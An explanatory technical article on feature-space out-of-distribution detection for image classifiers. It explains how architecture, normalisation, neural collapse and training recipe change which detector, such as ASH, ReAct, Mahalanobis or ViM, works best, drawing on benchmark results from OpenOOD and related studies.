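# How architecture, pretraining and training recipe change which feature-space out-of-distribution detector works

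## What does a feature-space out-of-distribution score read from a trained network?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained classifier belongs to none of the classes in its training set. For example, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, which contains about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has no class for the okapi, a relative of the giraffe with striped legs. Given a photograph of an okapi, the classifier still computes 1,000 probabilities that add up to one and returns the class with the largest, which may well be "zebra". A detector computes one more number from the same network, and that number should be lower for the okapi than for real zebras.

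There are dozens of ways to compute an out-of-distribution score. Many use the network's late internal features instead of its final outputs. A method that works very well on one network can be nearly useless on another, because the shape of the features depends on the network's architecture and how it was trained.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

In-distribution (ID) inputs belong to one of the training classes, and OOD inputs belong to none of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that standardises comparisons of OOD detectors, draws the line by label rather than appearance. A blurred photo of a dog is still ID for a classifier with dog classes, while a sharp photo of an okapi is OOD if the classifier has no okapi class.

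A post-hoc detector uses a trained classifier to score each input, without retraining the classifier. The user accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest as out-of-distribution (OOD). Choosing the threshold requires only in-distribution (ID) data. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting it so that 95% of ID inputs pass. The share of OOD inputs that also pass is the FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate), so lower is better.

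The other common metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here the positives are ID inputs and the negatives are OOD inputs. Suppose three ID images score 9, 7 and 4, and three OOD images score 8, 3 and 2. The ID image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. A threshold just below 4 accepts all three ID images, but it also accepts the OOD image that scores 8, so the false positive rate is one in three.

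An AUROC of 50% is chance, and a value below 50% means the score ranks inputs backwards. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) measured an AUROC of 89.68% for the detector ASH-S on one ImageNet network (ResNet-50) and 22.68% on another (ViT-B/16).

The FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Treating ID inputs as the positives instead changes what the FPR95 measures but, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, leaves the AUROC unchanged. Two FPR95 figures are comparable only if they use the same convention.

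Benchmarks also separate near-OOD test sets, which closely resemble the ID classes, from far-OOD sets, which resemble them less and are easier to detect. For the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 the split is based on content, with other everyday objects as near and house numbers and textures as far. That judgement is harder to make with the 1,000 varied ID classes of ImageNet-1k, so Zhang and colleagues split its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means hard for those detectors. The near sets are SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection of about 21,000 classes) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). The far sets are iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures (patterns) and OpenImage-O (mixed web images).

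### The feature extractor, the linear head and the logits

A modern image classifier splits cleanly in two. Nearly all of its layers form a feature extractor, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the penultimate features. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 of them. The last layer is a linear head, which multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, giving one number (a logit) per class:

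$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities.

Logit-based scores use only the $f_k$. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

They acknowledged that this number is a poor measure of confidence. Random noise fed to their classifier of handwritten digits got an average top probability of 91%. The number is still usable because real digits mostly got higher values than the noise, with an AUROC of 90%.

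The maximum logit skips the normalisation:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued for the maximum logit because ImageNet has many classes that look alike. Given a photograph of a dog, a network may split its probability over several similar breeds, so the maximum probability is low even though nothing about the photograph is unfamiliar. The logits for those breeds can all be high at once. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, switching from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit raised mean AUROC over five OOD sets from 85.2% to 87.2% and cut mean FPR95 from 41.3% to 35.8%. However, the maximum logit did worse on one kind of synthetic noise (79% against 89%). On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes hardly overlap, the two scores were practically tied (90.08% and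 90.22%).

The energy score takes all the logits together:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. (Strictly this is the negative energy, with the sign flipped so that ID inputs score higher.) Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derived it from energy-based models in physics, but the useful part for present purposes is an identity they prove for $T = 1$:

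$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The maximum logit and the energy score (the negative of the energy) both tend to be higher for ID inputs, and the log of the softmax score is the first minus the second. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 6, −2 and −3, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The maximum logit and the energy score are both 4 lower for the second set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an ID image from CIFAR-10 and an OOD photograph of a house number got softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

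On a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score cut average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and fell on two of the six sets, so the improvement looks much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. The energy score is close to the maximum logit. Kim and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 the largest logit makes up on average 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images.

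### What the features hold that the logits do not

A ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features linearly to 1,000 logits, so the feature vector can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A score computed only from the logits cannot detect how an out-of-distribution input changes the features along those directions. ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has 768 features, fewer than its 1,000 logits, so it need not have any such directions. Even where the logits do change, they compress the features into evidence for each class, and two very different feature vectors can produce similar evidence.

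Four families of detector use the features directly. Activation-shaping detectors such as ReAct, ASH and SCALE clip, prune or rescale the penultimate features before the head computes the logits, and then compute an ordinary score from those logits, most often the energy.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class mean. It uses a covariance matrix shared by all classes, so differences in directions where ID features vary a lot add little to the distance. The score doesn't use the head, but it requires the training data, or at least the means and covariance computed from them.

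Residual scores measure the part of a new feature vector that lies outside the subspace containing most of the variation among ID features. ViM, the residual detector that appears most often in comparisons, turns the size of that part into an extra "virtual" logit and compares it with the energy.

Norm scores use the length of all or part of the feature vector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes NeCo as using the relative length of the feature inside the main ID subspace, and NCI as combining the feature's length with its alignment to the classifier weights.

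### Two kinds of normalisation, two kinds of feature

All four families make some assumption about what features look like, and architectures differ on this in ways that are easy to state.

ResNets are convolutional networks built from blocks whose input is added back to their output. In the design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), each block ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then averages each channel over the whole image and passes these averages, the penultimate features, to the linear head. Because the averaged numbers are never negative, every penultimate feature is zero or more.

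He and colleagues also put batch normalisation after every convolution. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, defined it unit by unit: subtract the unit's mean, divide by its standard deviation, then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. During training the mean and variance come from the current small batch of images. In use, they are fixed estimates from the training data:

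$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. With everything but $x$ frozen, this applies the same linear rescaling to every input. If a unit averaged 3 in training with a standard deviation of 2, and an unusual image drives it to 23, the normalised value is 10, still far from the normalised training average of 0.

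Layer normalisation works across the units of a single input. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all $H$ units of a layer, for that one input, and do exactly the same in training and in use:

$$y_i = \frac{g_i}{\sigma}(a_i - \mu) + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_i (a_i - \mu)^2}$$

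The gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ are learned. Before they are applied, normalisation maps both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to (−1.22, 0, 1.22). For OOD detection, this means that some normalised values are negative, because they centre on zero, and that the overall size of the incoming vector is lost. Every normalised vector has length $\sqrt{H}$ until the gains and biases change it a little. Ioffe and Szegedy had objected to normalising each example by itself because it discards the absolute scale of the activations.

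Vision transformers (ViTs) use layer normalisation. They cut the image into patches and process the patches as a sequence, through blocks that combine attention with small feed-forward networks. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) describes layer normalisation in both parts of every block. ViTs usually add a "class token" to the sequence, and the vector at that token represents the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced ViT, reports that averaging over the patches, as a ResNet does, works about as well with a suitable learning rate. Kim and colleagues attribute the negative values in ViT features to layer normalisation.

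ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalisation, also has signed features, so they are not limited to transformers. Signed features are now more common than non-negative ones. Of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, only a ResNet-152 and a RegNet have penultimate features that cannot go negative.

### Neural collapse

Training also shapes the features, and one pattern it produces is directly relevant to distance scores. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 convolutional networks of three types on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. They used no data augmentation, whereas nearly all current ImageNet recipes do. As training went on, the penultimate-layer features settled into a simple arrangement.

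Write $\mu_c$ for the mean feature of class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the mean over all classes, and $C$ for the number of classes. Two covariance matrices describe the spread of the training features:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the scatter of individual images around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ is the scatter of the class means around the centre. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies:

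1. Variability collapse: $\Sigma_W \to 0$. Features of one class gather at their class mean.
2. Even spacing: the centred means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to $-1/(C-1)$, the widest separation that $C$ equally spaced vectors can have. The shape is a simplex.
3. Self-duality: the classifier weights $w_c$ line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
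4. Nearest-mean decisions: the head picks whichever class has the closest mean.

The second property requires enough feature dimensions. A simplex of $C$ points needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so ViT-B, with 768 features, cannot arrange the 1,000 ImageNet classes this way, as Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar*. ResNet-50 has more than enough features.

The standard measure of the first property is the ratio of within-class to between-class variability:

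$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which class means differ and returns zero along all others. Papyan and colleagues interpret the ratio as noise divided by signal, and it approaches zero as collapse proceeds. Other measurements track the lengths of the class means, the angles between them, and their alignment with the weights.

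A two-class example in the plane shows how the ratio behaves. Class A has features at (3, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), with mean (2, 0). Class B is the mirror image around (−2, 0). The overall mean is the origin, so

$$\Sigma_B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_B^{\dagger} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

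The trace of $\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is 1/8, and dividing by the number of classes, two, gives 0.0625. If every point moves halfway towards its class mean, the means stay the same, both entries of $\Sigma_W$ fall to 1/8, and the ratio falls by a factor of four to about 0.016.

The vertical spread does not affect the ratio, because both class means sit on the horizontal axis and the pseudoinverse is therefore zero in the vertical direction. A low ratio means that the classes are tight in the directions that separate them, but it doesn't measure their spread in the remaining directions, where an unfamiliar input might show up.

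### Why collapse might help a detector, and why it might not

In the same picture, an unfamiliar input at (2, 3) lies directly above the mean of class A. If the head is self-dual, its weights point along the horizontal axis, so the logits depend only on the first coordinate and all three logit-based scores are the same for this input as for the mean of class A. A distance score gives the two different values. In the looser version of the example, the standard deviation within a class is 0.71 in each direction, so the unfamiliar input lies 4.2 standard deviations from the nearest mean. In the tighter version it lies 8.5 standard deviations away. The ID points lie 1.4 standard deviations from their nearest mean in both versions. Kim and Yoon found a related pattern in real networks, where an ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, while OOD images are comparatively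 far from every mean.

All of this assumes that the unfamiliar input stays where it is while the clusters tighten, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The classification loss rewards the network for separating A from B. The vertical coordinate doesn't help with that, so training can shrink it towards zero for every input. The unfamiliar image would then land at (2, 0), on top of class A, and no score computed from those features could distinguish it from class A.

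There is some evidence for each side. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test data and worse transfer to another task. Transfer would be expected to suffer if the network had discarded information it did not need to tell its own classes apart. By contrast, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse improved OOD detection but hurt generalisation to OOD data. Papyan and colleagues presented collapse as a benefit, and test accuracy rose in most of their networks after training error reached zero, by a median of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, though, two of their three networks lost accuracy over that period.

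The 2022 paper also found that, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the collapse seen on training images did not appear on test images. This matters more for detection than for accuracy, because a distance score takes its means and covariance from training images and applies them to new ones. In the two-class example, suppose the training points cluster more tightly but the new ID points do not. The new ID points then lie 2.8 standard deviations from their mean instead of 1.4, and the unfamiliar input lies 8.5 away instead of 4.2. Every distance doubles, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC stay the same.

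## Do detector rankings really change from one network to another?

A post-hoc detector can run on any classifier with the same few lines of code, but its scores aren't equally good on all of them. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls these detectors "model-agnostic" and lists this as an advantage, because the procedure applies to convolutional networks and vision transformers alike, whatever the training loss. However, ASH-S falls far below chance on a ViT-B/16.

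### The OpenOOD benchmarks

Before 2022 there was no common test. Papers chose their own OOD sets and image preprocessing, and some reported results only where their method did well. Yang and colleagues set up nine benchmarks and reimplemented, in one codebase, 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection. They concluded that post-hoc detectors were generally no worse than methods that need a special training run.

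The 2024 successor, OpenOOD v1.5, supports 40 methods and has four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. For the three smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated the training three times. For ImageNet-1k, they downloaded a trained ResNet-50 from torchvision, a model library.

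Many detectors have a setting to tune, such as the share of activations that ASH removes, and earlier papers sometimes chose it by looking at the test data. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside some ID and OOD images for validation, with no class shared between the OOD validation and test images. For the final test, they use the setting with the best AUROC on the validation images.

The table gives near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC for six of their post-hoc detectors. KNN (k-nearest neighbours) scores an input by the distance from its features to those of the k-th closest training example. Relative Mahalanobis takes the ordinary Mahalanobis score and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all ID features.

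| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
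| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |

On CIFAR-10, KNN has the best near-OOD result of any post-hoc detector in the benchmark, 15 points ahead of ASH. On ImageNet-1k, ASH is the best post-hoc detector on both the near and far sets, and KNN does worse than the plain softmax baseline on the near sets. Chance variation between training runs can't explain the CIFAR-10 gap, because the standard deviation over the three runs was 1.04 points for ASH and 0.20 for KNN.

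The middle column uses a ResNet-18, as the CIFAR-10 column does, but the images come from ImageNet. ASH trails the softmax baseline on near-OOD by 13 points for CIFAR-10 and by one point for ImageNet-200. So most of the change in ASH's standing appears when the training data and OOD test sets change, before the switch to the deeper network.

In the last column, plain Mahalanobis distance scores 55.44% on near-OOD inputs, barely better than chance. Replacing it with ASH based on this column alone would be a poor choice for many other ImageNet networks.

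Zhang and colleagues also found that methods that change training lost their advantage at larger scale. LogitNorm, which trains the network on normalised logits, beat every post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, scoring 92.33% on near-OOD data and 96.74% on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1k it scored 74.62% and 91.54%, well below ASH on a network with ordinary training.

Rankings can change even when the network stays the same. In the benchmark's full-spectrum detection test, the ID test set also contains corrupted, stylised and newly collected images of the ID classes, which a detector should accept. With the same ResNet-50 and near-OOD sets, adding these images cut the AUROC of the softmax baseline from 76.02% to 60.79%. GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient at the last layer, fell less, from 72.96% to 62.70%, and so moved ahead of the baseline.

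### The same tests on transformers

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1k test with two transformers from torchvision, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the second of which computes attention within local windows. ASH and ReAct, their two strongest detectors on ResNet-50, both dropped sharply, while relative Mahalanobis did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet. They had expected the transformers to do better overall, because more accurate classifiers tend to be better at OOD detection, and these two classify about 81% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76% for the ResNet-50. They found no clear advantage, and suspected that most post-hoc detectors suit the convolutional networks they were designed on.

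*Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives exact AUROCs for the two architectures on the same test sets:

| Detector | Near-OOD, ResNet-50 | Near-OOD, ViT-B/16 | Far-OOD, ResNet-50 | Far-OOD, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.24 | 53.60 | 95.76 | 51.26 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.85 | 80.04 | 86.36 | 92.59 |
| ViM | 71.82 | 76.99 | 92.63 | 92.82 |
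| Mahalanobis | 54.67 | 78.97 | 74.04 | 92.58 |

ASH goes from the best of the four detectors on the ResNet to the worst on the ViT, on both kinds of test set, and on the ViT it is only slightly better than chance. Plain Mahalanobis gains 24 points on near-OOD and 19 on far-OOD. ViM's far-OOD result hardly changes, so some detectors are much more sensitive to the network than others. Relative Mahalanobis is in between, since it does better on the ViT but was already usable on the ResNet.

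GradNorm, like ASH, does well on one network and badly on another. Zhang and colleagues measured a far-OOD AUROC of 90.25% for it on ResNet-50, but *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 41.75% on ViT-B/16, which is worse than chance.

Detector rankings also change on Swin-T. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ASH has an average AUROC of 45.37% over the five OpenOOD test sets for ImageNet-1k, against 79.57% for KNN and 87.16% for relative Mahalanobis on features scaled to unit length. SCALE, another activation-shaping detector and one of the best on ResNet-50, lets through 85.42% of OOD images at the usual threshold, against 57.92% for the maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline.

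### Hundreds of networks and few scores

OpenOOD compares many detectors on a handful of networks. The earlier *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares 525 public ImageNet-1k classifiers, but uses the maximum softmax probability for nearly all of its comparisons.

Their OOD images came from ImageNet-21k, minus the classes that overlap with ImageNet-1k by name or category. They built a separate test for each network. For every OOD class, they averaged the network's confidence over 150 images and treated a higher average as harder for that network. They sorted the classes from easy to hard, took groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes at eleven evenly spaced points in that order, and measured AUROC on 50 other images per class. This gives a curve for each network that shows how AUROC changes from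 its easiest OOD classes to its hardest.

All the curves fall to near chance at the hard end. A vision transformer, ViT-L/32 at a resolution of 384 pixels, had the highest curve at every level, and a subset of ViTs beat all other models. Networks with higher classification accuracy tended to detect OOD inputs better. Distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, also consistently helped. Galil and colleagues found that a detection algorithm that helps on average can worsen detection on some networks and at some difficulty levels, so they advised choosing the network and detector as a pair.

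Galil and colleagues found an advantage for some ViTs in a large collection. Zhang and colleagues saw no advantage for transformers, but they tested only one ViT and one Swin. Both results can be right if ViTs differ a lot from one another.

Zhang and colleagues raised a more serious problem with the method. Each test depends on the network and the score, so the hardest group for the softmax score contains different images from the hardest group for ASH, and the two AUROCs are not directly comparable. The design is better suited to measuring how one network's performance changes as difficulty increases than to ranking detectors.

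Galil and colleagues had a good reason to build it that way, though. An earlier hard test set, ImageNet-O, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Every other model in their collection did better on it than ResNet-50, as you would expect from a test set made of that network's mistakes.

### One complete reversal

Neither kind of study tests many detectors on each of many networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) does, using 44 public ImageNet classifiers and the same five OOD test sets as OpenOOD v1.5. Its FPR95 counts ID inputs as positives, so a detector that assigned scores at random would get 95%.

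Two of their networks illustrate this. One is a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes other images away. It classifies 78.7% of ImageNet validation images correctly. The other is a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k with the "augreg" recipe, a carefully chosen mix of data augmentation and regularisation, and it classifies 84.5% correctly. The table shows the average FPR95 and rank of five detectors on each network.

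| Detector | Contrastive ResNet-50 | Rank | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k, augreg | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 40.6 | 1 | 94.9 | 5 |
| KNN | 47.0 | 2 | 54.3 | 4 |
| Energy | 47.3 | 3 | 33.7 | 3 |
| ViM | 72.0 | 4 | 26.9 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 5 | 25.7 | 1 |

The ranking of detectors reverses completely between the ResNet and the ViT. The best detector on each network does about as well as chance on the other. If someone chose a detector on one network and used it on the other, the system would accept nearly every unfamiliar image, and the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

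These are two extreme rows out of 44, and the perfect reversal of five detectors depends partly on which five the table includes. Adding the maximum softmax probability would break the reversal, because the energy score beats that baseline on both networks (the baseline's FPR95 is 54.0% on the ResNet and 46.5% on the ViT). Across all 44 networks, ASH-S beats the softmax baseline on only one, the contrastive ResNet-50, and plain Mahalanobis loses to it on just three. So on these networks ASH-S usually fails and Mahalanobis usually does reasonably well, the opposite of what the ResNet-50 column of OpenOOD v1.5 suggests.

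Averages over the grid hide large differences between networks. The energy score and the softmax baseline have nearly the same average FPR95, 53.0% and 52.7%, but energy is 13 points better on the ViT in the table and 24 points worse on a ResNet-50 with a more ordinary training recipe.

The ranking also reverses among the CIFAR-100 classifiers that Müller and Hein tested. On a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 26.28% and ASH 93.98%. On ResNeXt-29, a small convolutional network, ASH did better, with 72.59% against 77.67% for Mahalanobis. Both ResNeXt figures are poor, and choosing the better detector there gains very little.

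The Mahalanobis score comes close to avoiding this problem if the features are first scaled to unit length. Its FPR95 is then 44.5% on the contrastive ResNet and 28.3% on the ViT, close to the best detector's result on each. Across the 44 networks, this version has the lowest average FPR95, 34.9%, and is the best detector on 30, but another detector does better on the other 14.

### ID images in the OOD test sets

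Some of these numbers may be unreliable because many OOD test sets contain ID objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k for objects from the 1,000 ID classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from the widely used subset of Places, a collection of scene photographs, 41.6% from SSB-hard, which supplies most of the near-OOD images in OpenOOD v1.5, and 25.6% from Textures. The share was only 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist. It was still 38.2% for the OOD images that Galil and colleagues had filtered by class name.

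Some of this comes from overlap between the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1k has a class "hay". The rest is incidental, such as the photographs of zebras in the "striped" class of Textures.

Such images lower the scores of good networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The flying fox is OOD, but "orange" is an ImageNet class. A ViT confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a missed OOD input. A ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection.

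ID images in the OOD test sets would tend to hide a difference between detectors rather than produce the reversal, because they make detectors look more alike than they are. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from four of the most contaminated test sets and rescored a ViT. FPR95 fell for both detectors they tried, in some cases by more than half, and it fell further for Mahalanobis than for the softmax baseline. On Places, for instance, it dropped 26.3 points for Mahalanobis and 19.6 for the baseline.

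As a replacement they built NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), the smaller of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. They started with 64 classes they judged to be outside ImageNet-1k, most of them species from the iNaturalist website. They then inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an ID object, along with any doubtful cases. They also had to research some of the class definitions. The ImageNet class "orangutan" also carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they decided that a Sumatran orangutan could still count as ID. A northern elephant seal is not a "sea lion", because it has no external ears.

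The ranking also reverses on NINCO alone. *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ASH's AUROC on NINCO falls from 83.37% with ResNet-50 to 53.07% with ViT-B/16, while Mahalanobis's rises from 62.19% to 86.49%. These changes are about the same as on the full near-OOD group, so contaminated test sets don't explain the reversal.

The best detector still varies between clean test sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares several of these sets and adds a new one, made of 655 images from ImageNet-1k's validation set. The new set is much harder than NINCO, with a lowest FPR95 of 65.0% against 16.9%. The Mahalanobis score on unit-length features was best on both, but NECO, a norm score, was best on ImageNet-OOD, another cleaned set.

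### Tuning on OOD images

Another worry is that benchmarks choose detector settings using OOD images, which someone deploying a classifier may not have. Separate validation classes reduce this problem in OpenOOD v1.5 but don't remove it. For ImageNet-1k, the OOD validation set is 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets. The benchmark therefore tunes detector settings on images much like some of the test images.

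Tuning could inflate the results of ASH and ReAct, which each have a percentile to choose, but not those of the Mahalanobis score, which has no settings. Yet ASH falls to chance on ViT-B/16 while the Mahalanobis score improves, the opposite of what we would expect if tuning caused the ranking changes.

The opposite mistake, understating what ASH can do on an unusual network by keeping its default settings, is more plausible. Krumpl (2026), in a study of ResNet-50s with 56 different training recipes, warns that detectors' default settings usually suit a plain recipe and that using them elsewhere can bias a comparison. Krumpl therefore retuned every detector on held-out ID and OOD images. But on the ViT-B/16 in the reversal table, ASH-S trails Mahalanobis by 69 points, which is a very large gap for a better percentile to close.

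### Architecture, data and recipe change together

The main caveat in interpreting these results is that the contrastive ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 in the reversal table differ in architecture, pretraining data and training recipe. Any or all of these differences could have caused the reversal.

The OpenOOD comparison has the same weakness, even though all three of its ImageNet networks come from torchvision. Torchvision has released two generations of weights, and the second uses a newer training recipe. Xiong (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection*, puts the library's ViT-B/16 and Swin-T in the second generation. The ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used, with an accuracy of 76.18%, is from the first. Xiong found that second-generation networks classify better but detect OOD inputs worse, and that this also holds between two versions of ResNet-50.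 Some of the apparent difference between ResNets and transformers may therefore come from the training recipe.

Müller and Hein's grid includes a second ResNet-50 with the same layers but without the contrastive training, which allows a partial check. Its accuracy is slightly higher, at 80.9%. The FPR95 of Mahalanobis drops from 95.5% on the contrastive network to 49.5% on this one, moving it from last of the five detectors to first. ASH-S rises from 40.6% to 80.3%, and the energy score from 47.3% to 95.9%, which is no better than random. A change in training recipe is therefore enough to reorder the detectors, even when the architecture stays the same.

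## Why do activation-shaping detectors work on some ResNets and fail on transformers?

The ReAct, ASH and SCALE papers tested their activation-shaping detectors on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose features are never negative. The way these detectors edit the features depends on that property.

### ReAct clips the largest features

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared a ResNet-50's features on ImageNet photographs (ID) and on nature photographs (OOD). On the ID images, every unit had about the same average value. On the OOD images, the averages varied a lot between units, and a few were very high. These high values can raise a logit and make the network look confident about an unfamiliar image.

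ReAct removes the excess in four steps:

1. Collect the penultimate features of many ID images.
2. Set a threshold $c$ at a percentile $p$ of those values. With $p = 90$, nine in ten ID values lie below $c$.
3. For a new input, replace every feature above $c$ with $c$, so that $\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c)$.
4. Pass $\bar h$ through the head and compute the energy score.

For a classification head with one class, four weights of 1 and no bias, the energy score is the sum of the features. An ID input with features (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4. An OOD input with features (0, 0, 0, 5) scores 5, when it should score lower than the ID input. Clipping each feature at 1 leaves the ID score at 4 and cuts the OOD score to 1.

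On a ResNet-50, ReAct cut the energy score's average FPR95 across four OOD test sets from 58.41% to 31.43%. The gain was largest on iNaturalist (55.72% to 20.38%) and small on Textures (53.72% to 47.30%). The results depended heavily on the clipping percentile. Clipping at the 99th percentile gave an average FPR95 of 44.57%, and clipping at the 65th gave 74.62%, worse than no clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile by tuning on images of random Gaussian noise instead of real OOD photographs.

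### Where the large values come from

They attribute this to batch normalisation, whose stored mean and standard deviation fit only ID images. When an OOD image drives a unit far outside its usual range, nothing brings its activation back into range.

To test this, they replaced the ID statistics with statistics estimated from a batch of OOD images. The abnormal activations disappeared, and the AUROC of the energy score on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This is good evidence that mismatched statistics cause much of the problem on this network, but the method isn't a usable detector because it requires a batch of inputs already known to be OOD.

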